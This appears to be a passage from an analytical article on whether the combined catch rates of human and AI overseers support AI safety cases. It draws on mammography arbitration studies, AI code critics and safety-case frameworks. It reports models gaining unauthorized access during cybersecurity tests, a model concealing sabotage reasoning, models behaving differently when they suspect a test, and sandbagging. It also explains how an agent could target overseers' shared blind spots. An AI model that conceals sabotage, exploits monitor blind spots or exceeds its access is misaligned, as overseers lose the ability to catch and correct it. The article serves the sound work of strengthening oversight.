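| Same half is hard for both | 0.5% | 17.5% | 91% |
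| Each finds a different half hard | 2.5% | 3.5% | 97% |

In the second row, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than the 94% that independence predicts. This can happen in Littlewood and Miller's version of the model, where the two sides can use different methods. The possibility of negative covariance is the best argument for pairing a person with an AI, but their different methods have to lead them to miss different actions.

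Testing can't always settle whether overseers' misses are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. AI oversight could run into the same limit at much lower reliability. To show with 95% confidence that two overseers jointly miss fewer than one harmful action in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 harmful actions without a joint miss.

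#### A person as one of the two versions

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) applied this way of thinking to a person and a computer aid in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treating the two as different components of a redundant system. The group later studied computer-aided detection (CAD), in which software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast.

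A CAD user sees the software's marks before deciding, so the reader and the software aren't separate components. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalyzed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The software helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones, and an average over all readers can hide that difference.

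When either overseer can stop an action, the pair could catch fewer harmful actions if the person becomes less careful after seeing that the AI raised no alarm. Suppose the AI catches 80 of 100 harmful actions and a person working separately would catch 70% of the remaining 20, for a total of 94. If the person's rate falls to 40% because they saw that the AI raised no alarm, the total falls to 88. Each overseer should therefore decide whether to raise an alarm before seeing the other's decision.

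### Breast screening before and after arbitration

Breast screening offers the best evidence on how an arbitration panel changes the union of what two readers flag. In the UK, two people usually read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centers also arbitrate every case that both readers want to recall. Researchers can replace the second reader with an AI and count the cancers that at least one reader flags before arbitration, or those still recalled after it.

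Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this replacement with a Google AI and past mammograms from 115,973 women. Detection rose by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on which cases a center sends to arbitration. The human-AI pair caught 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the readers had caught. The simulation could show how many cancers would reach arbitration but could not show what the arbitrators would decide.

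The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate as they normally would. Follow-up lasted 39 months, so the study could also count cancers that nobody had found at the time. Some caused symptoms before the next screening (interval cancers), and others were found at the next screening three years later.

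The numbers of cancers in this table come from the published percentages:

| Cancers | Total | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| **All** | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

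Before arbitration, the human-AI pair flagged 70 more cancers than the two humans. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could be due to chance. The union scores were 65.4% of all cancers for the human-AI pair and 55.7% for the two humans, and the final results were 49.2% and 48.0%. A forecast based on the union scores would have greatly overestimated the improvement from the whole procedure.

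The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged: 13 from the original screening, 28 interval cancers and 52 from the next screening. One center also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, so the total isn't quite a count of AI-only detections.

The dismissals were not especially careless. Arbitration cut the number of healthy women the human-AI pair would have recalled from about 5,300 to 1,440. That is 33 fewer unnecessary recalls for every cancer dismissed, including cancers that only the human had flagged. An either-can-stop rule would have dismissed none of the flagged cancers, but it would have recalled more than one woman in ten.

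For cancers that nobody had found at the time, though, the arbitrators could hardly tell the AI's correct flags from its false alarms. Based on its published detection rates, the AI flagged about 105 of these cancers, and the arbitrators dismissed 80, or roughly 76%. They also dismissed 74% of its flags on healthy women. They did much better with cancers found at the original screening, but human readers had already shown they could recognize those.

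Not every dismissed flag was a real catch. Of the 84 dismissed cancers whose position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. Recalling those women might have led to further tests in the wrong part of the breast. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could consult but the AI could not. A lump that hasn't changed in three years looks less worrying, so the arbitrators probably dismissed some flags because of evidence that is usually reliable.

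#### Dismissed flags in live screening

Warren and colleagues could count dismissed cancers because they used old images. Three studies tested an AI as an extra reader in live screening, with humans reviewing whatever it flagged. None of them reports how many of the dismissed flags were cancers.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied 54,991 women in Sweden (*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*). de Vries, Lip and colleagues used an AI to recheck women in Scotland whom the routine process had cleared (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues studied 15,356 women in Germany (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

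| Study | Reviews of AI-only flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers among the dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | No count given |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | Three-year follow-up not yet available |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | Counted as healthy |

Lehnen and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for two readers plus AI, but their method guaranteed that result. They counted every woman the review didn't recall as free of cancer, so no missed cancer could appear in the full procedure's score.

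Some reviews appear to have dismissed the AI's flags too quickly. In the Swedish trial, reviewers recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. The two groups were almost the same size, yet the AI's group yielded 19 cancers and the radiologists' group nine. The reviewers therefore gave more weight to the source that yielded fewer cancers, though the figures don't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI flags they dismissed.

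Simulation and practice can agree more closely than they did in the London study. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* predicted that using an AI as an extra reader would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women, and de Vries and colleagues found 1.0 more per 1,000 in live use. Their AI could only add detections to a completed double reading, whereas the AI in London replaced one of the readers.

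Warning a reader directly can also work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system with an AI "safety net" for suspicious mammograms. Radiologists saw its warning 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These figures don't show how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected warnings.

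The strongest positive result comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. An AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and then supported their decisions. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. People made the final decisions in this trial too, so human review doesn't have to cancel out the AI's contribution.

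### AI critics and code review

Code review has the same trade-off, but reviewers can often check an alarm on the spot. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To get code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example.

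CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false claims and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{quality score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticized},$$

where the quality score came from a model trained on human ratings. A larger $\lambda$ favors critiques that raise more points. It works like an alarm threshold, so a bug count means little unless the number of invented bugs appears beside it.

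In the human-AI teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They deleted comments often and added their own less often, so they acted more like a panel than like a second overseer. The teams caught about as many bugs as AI critics alone and invented fewer. The contractors removed false alarms without the heavy losses seen in London. They could run the code to check whether a claimed bug was real, whereas an arbitrator can't run a test without recalling the woman, which may explain the difference.

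By 2026 the comparison had moved to entire software projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from 1,000 real code changes that contained bugs. Human reviewers had found the bug in half of them before the change became part of the main program, while in the other half people found it only later. The best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second.

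The second figure matters more for a union, because the original reviewers had missed all of those bugs. If they normally catch a share $r$ of the bugs that eventually come to light, then adding this AI would give

$$\text{union}=r+0.642\,(1-r).$$

That is 82% for $r=0.5$ and 93% for $r=0.8$. We can't get $r$ from the benchmark, because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of early and late discoveries. The benchmark also includes only bugs that people eventually found, so it leaves out any bug that only an AI would notice.

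The results also don't show how often the AI would hold up a sound change, because every change in the test contains a known bug. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, which the models couldn't have seen in training. More findings don't guarantee better reviews, either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

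Human and AI reviews overlap much less when they cover code quality in general. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes on which people had made 447 suggestions. It repeated only 10% of those suggestions but raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. The union of useful suggestions was therefore much larger than either list, but to get all of it, a developer would also have had to read the roughly 60% of ChatGPT's extra comments that were not meaningful.

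Automated testing can remove that burden. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until something makes it crash. In *Following Dragons* (2026), a person and a language model separately annotated the same 37 functions to steer a fuzzer toward likely bugs. Fuzzing with the model's annotations found 24 bugs, nine of which did not turn up with the person's annotations. Since fuzzing is partly random, another run with the person's annotations might have found some of those nine. But anyone can reproduce a crash, so a developer can keep the findings from both sets of annotations without asking a panel which annotator to believe.

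## What a union score can and cannot support in a safety case

When either the human or the AI can stop an action alone, a union score for harmful actions measures what the system catches. Otherwise, it measures what the system might have caught, and a developer who uses the score in a safety case has to account for the difference.

### Breaking "oversight is adequate" into claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer could make a safety case, a method already used in six British industries. The developer describes the whole system, including its software and staff, and the setting where it will run, then lists the unacceptable outcomes. After justifying any assumptions about the setting, the developer breaks the system into parts and argues that neither the parts nor their interactions are likely to cause those outcomes. The case covers a limited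 period, called the deployment window, and a stated level of risk, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by what makes the system safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting (inability), unable to cause one given the safeguards around it (control), able to cause one but reliably well behaved (trustworthiness), or judged safe by credible AI advisors (deference). Human review is a safeguard, so a safety case that depends on it is at least partly a control argument.

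"Oversight is adequate" is too vague to test. For a company's internal coding agent, it might break down like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: every action that could do serious harm reaches the overseers | A list of everywhere the agent runs, checked against logs | Some copies run where nobody is looking |
| Detection: the overseers catch at least a stated share of harmful actions | Tests with planted harmful actions | Real harmful actions are harder to spot |
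| Trust: the AI overseer reports what it finds | Tests of the overseer itself | It has the same faults as the agent |
| Response: an alarm stops the action in time | Timed drills | The agent acts faster than anyone can respond |
| Tolerance: the actions that get through do limited harm | Access limits and backups | One miss may do irreversible damage |

Safety engineers call such a rebuttal a defeater. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) list six claims of their own, starting with coverage, capability (called detection in this table) and trust. They deliberately leave out blocking and containment, which the last two rows cover.

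A union score is evidence only about detection, and oversight can also fail in any of the other rows. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. No pair of overseers could have caught the fourth incident by reviewing only the transcripts in the first search.

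An alarm also has to trigger a response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, and warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Speed is one such limit. A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists AI that acts faster than its overseers can respond as an unresolved defeater, rated high.

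#### How existing cases treat human judgment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from AISI, outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI research agent. The agent learns to be honest by debating another AI system in front of human judges, or an AI simulation of them. The case depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, good debaters give mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low during deployment, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

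The claim about correct answers depends on the judges, so Buhl and colleagues add a narrower claim that the judges' systematic error stays within a limit. Trial debates could provide evidence for this. They list three defeaters: nobody knows how low the limit has to be, good judging in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and judges may have biases that nobody has noticed. Their sketch ignores random errors because these should average out over training. Errors don't average out in live oversight, because each harmful action the team misses can cause damage.

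Google DeepMind relied on oversight less explicitly in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm. One premise was that people under ordinary company oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that this premise rested on an intuitive analogy. As a counterexample, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 without anyone being stealthy, when a faulty software release sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes. They add that AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically review, and that many copies can fail in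 the same way at once.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which reuses parts of DeepMind's case, withdraws a step labeled "oversight equivalence" for lack of evidence. A developer with a similar gap might be tempted to fill it with a union score, because the score at least provides a number for oversight.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is useful because some of the company's monitoring happens only after the agent has acted. Detection at that point can help undo reversible damage, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

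### Why the direction of the error matters

Testers often use upper bounds to be cautious, accepting that they may overestimate the danger. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a red team (people who play the adversary) trains it for related tasks, gives it good tools and lets it try repeatedly. If the model still fails, it would probably fail with less help too.

A union score errs just as generously, but it overestimates the protection. Suppose the overseers face $n$ harmful actions, the real procedure catches a share $c$ of them, and the union score is $U$. The number missed is $n(1-c)$, but a developer who uses the union score reports $n(1-U)$. The true number is larger by a factor of

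$$\frac{1-c}{1-U}.$$

In the earlier example, overseers who caught 80% and 70% of harmful actions had a union of 94%. Suppose that in practice the two confer, and their joint verdicts catch 82%. A safety case based on the union would estimate 6 missed actions per 100 when the real figure is 18, three times as many. The error looks smaller when comparing catch rates, because 94 is just 15% more than 82. The same 12-point gap also understates misses by a larger factor as the union approaches 100%. With a union of 99% and a real catch rate of 87%, there would be 13 times as many misses as the safety case estimated.

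When a safety case counts oversight as a protection, the cautious figure to use is a lower bound on what the real procedure catches. If the team caught 82 of 100 test actions, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is 12% to 27%, so a cautious developer would plan for 27 misses per 100.

### Five substitutions and how to test for them

#### Potential for performance

The 94% is what the team could have caught if it had always believed the right member. Experiments give little reason to expect a team to do that. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tuned captured almost none of the headroom. Shi and colleagues tested rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination they kept the rule that did best on the test items, which should inflate the results, but these rules still averaged 0.3 points below the better single overseer.

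To measure what the team actually stops, rather than what it could have caught, a developer has to run the complete procedure on the same harmful actions and count how many it stops. Without that count, the developer can't safely assume that the team matches even the better overseer's 80%, because a panel that can dismiss alarms may do worse than that overseer alone.

#### Average for worst case

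In the 80%/70% example, the two overseers together caught 91% of the harmful actions when the same half was hard for both. If every harmful action came from that half, they would catch only 82.5% and miss nearly twice as many.

An agent that wanted to do harm could favor the hard half. This is why Clymer and colleagues have control arguments assume that some models and users follow their best available strategy. If $c_k$ is the catch rate for harm of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the test, the two figures are

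$$\text{average}=\sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad \text{worst case}=\min_k c_k,$$

and a control argument needs the worst case. Some pairs hold up well by this standard. When each overseer found a different half hard, the average was 97% and each half alone gave at least 96.5%, so an agent would gain almost nothing by choosing. A pair like that is worth more than its average suggests.

If a safety case reports only overall accuracy, readers can also miss a decline in how well a team catches unsafe cases. When Shi and colleagues gave human committees two forms of AI assistance, accuracy across all the datasets changed by no more than two points. But on detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one form and to 84.9% with the other, while accuracy on safe plans rose. With the first form, the committees missed about 19% of the unsafe plans, up from about 10%.

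The remedy is to report a catch rate for each kind of harm and base the argument on the lowest. This requires many test cases of each kind, because even if the overseers catch all ten examples of one kind, their true miss rate for it could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Averages are enough in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The developer then has to prove that the setting is low-stakes. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error has the worst possible outcome.

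#### Ordinary errors for deliberate concealment

Much of the evidence on union scores comes from unintentional mistakes, such as wrong facts and failed puzzles. An agent that hides sabotage, however, has to make its work look normal to everyone who checks it, so the person and the AI overseer may miss the same sabotage even if they rarely miss the same unintentional mistakes.

Models differ in how openly they misbehave. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of the cases where it continued a sabotage attempt, compared with 5% to 8% for the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. A catch rate measured on the older models could therefore be too high for the newer one.

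To test whether overseers can catch actions designed to escape notice, a developer can tune the overseers on other data and score them only on such actions. Of the datasets Xu and colleagues used, SHADE-Arena comes closest to this test, and the union score on it was barely better than chance.

Such a test is only as good as the people or models who design the actions. Clymer and colleagues require a red team that can compete with the AI system at finding harmful strategies. A model playing the attacker might also hold back on purpose (sandbagging), which would make the overseers look better than they are. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of proof against sandbagging among the gaps in DeepMind's case.

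#### Test conditions for deployment

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so this figure doesn't measure how often its behavior changed.

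A measurement by Anthropic comes closer to the question of behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the company's audit transcripts scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A safety case needs evidence of evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

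If a model behaves better under test, the overseers see fewer harmful actions than they would in deployment, and perhaps different ones, so their union score comes from a sample that doesn't represent deployment. A model's belief that it's in a test is no protection either. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

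Reviewers in deployment also work under different conditions from raters in a test. A rater who meets a deceptive transcript every few minutes may stay more alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful action in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues name alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight. Reviewers may also get AI assistance that the raters didn't have. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6%. That drop would lower the union score from 78.0% to about 72%, although overall human accuracy hardly changed. The comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of assistance, so some of the drop may have other causes.

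A safeguard may not be running as the safety case describes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed earlier.

The most direct check is to plant harmless imitations of harmful actions in real traffic, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and compare the catch rate with the one from the laboratory. To check the model, a developer would compare how it behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Until these checks are done, a good laboratory result supports only a modest conclusion. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack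 the ability in deployment.

#### One date for another

A union score applies to one version of the agent, one version of the AI overseer and one group of people at a certain level of practice, and all three change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked how the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor changed between May and December 2026. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

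*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases for justifying systems that are already built, whereas other industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The problem is worse for AI because developers keep adding capabilities that could undermine the case. Barrett and colleagues therefore want every safety case to state what observation would invalidate it, and Clymer and colleagues want auditors who can revoke approval when such evidence appears.

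Repeating the test with planted actions would show when a catch rate is out of date. An auditor would need roughly 70 planted actions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 70%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is few enough to repeat the test after every major model update.

### What the score is good evidence for

A union score can refute a claim of protection because it is an upper bound. Suppose a developer promises that a better routing rule will choose between the reviewer and the AI well enough to catch 95% of harmful actions. In a test, at least one of them caught 85 of 100. The 95% interval for the union ends at 91%, so no routing rule can be expected to reach 95% on actions like these. Lucky guesses raise the union score, so the refutation is even stronger if some of the catches were lucky. Wrong reference answers could weaken it by hiding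 real catches, so the developer should check those before giving up. A stronger overseer or a procedure that produces new answers might still reach 95%.

A large gap between the union and the team, once corrected for guessing, also shows where to invest. Better routing is worth trying on FACTS Search, where people's corrections clearly weren't guesses and a simple deferral rule recovered some of them. On the deception transcripts, where the corrections may have been guesses, investing in better evidence or more skilled reviewers would probably help more. Shi and colleagues use their oracle score this way when they present complementarity as an engineering target.

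Changes in the union score can be useful even when its level isn't. If the score on a fixed set of planted actions drops from one version of the agent to the next, the most that any routing rule could catch has dropped too, and the developer learns this without building one.

A union score gives a safety case the most support under an either-can-stop rule, because the system then actually made the 94 catches in 100 that the score counts. The developer still has to show that the overseers decided separately and that no later step can dismiss their alarms, as arbitration did in the London screening study.

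### Three claims and the evidence to ask for

Suppose a developer has tested a reviewer and an AI monitor on 100 planted harmful actions. Working separately, they let six actions past both of them. When they conferred, they caught 82. Here are three claims the developer might make:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Our reviewer and AI monitor, working together, catch 94% of harmful actions." | Unsupported. When they worked together, they caught 82%. |
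| "On these 100 actions, no rule for choosing between the two separate verdicts could have caught more than 94." | Supported by the union score alone. |
| "Either overseer can halt an action, so we expect to stop at least 88% of harmful actions of the tested kinds until the next model update." | Supported with conditions. |

The developer can claim a catch rate of at least 88%, the low end of the interval around 94 catches in 100. This claim requires that each overseer decides before seeing the other's verdict, that a halt takes effect before the harm, that nobody can override an alarm, and that the planted actions resemble what the agent would do in deployment, including anything it would try to hide. If the two overseers confer instead, the developer can make a similar claim with 73%, the low end of the interval around 82 catches in 100.

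Outside reviewers can't always get the evidence to check such conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's report alone. The three reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case without an adequate description of how its oversight worked in practice. A reviewer of a claim about human-AI oversight should ask for:

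- Each overseer's separate verdict and the final outcome for every test action, so that dismissed alarms are visible.
- The written procedure, including who can overrule an alarm, and how long a halt takes compared with how quickly the agent could do harm.
- The catch rate for each kind of harm, with the number of cases behind it.
- Who designed the concealed actions, what access they had, and whether anyone tuned the overseers on the same material.
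- How often the agent suspected a test, and what it did differently when it did.
- Results from planted actions in live traffic, with the number of false alarms.
- The versions of the agent and the AI overseer, the date of the test, and the findings that would void the claim.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend a "risk case", a counterargument that reviewers read alongside the safety case. For the either-can-stop claim, it could start from the six actions that got past both overseers. If those six have nothing in common, 94% may be a fair estimate of the catch rate for similar actions. If they share a feature, the overseers have a common blind spot, and the miss rate in deployment will depend on how often the agent's harmful actions have that feature.
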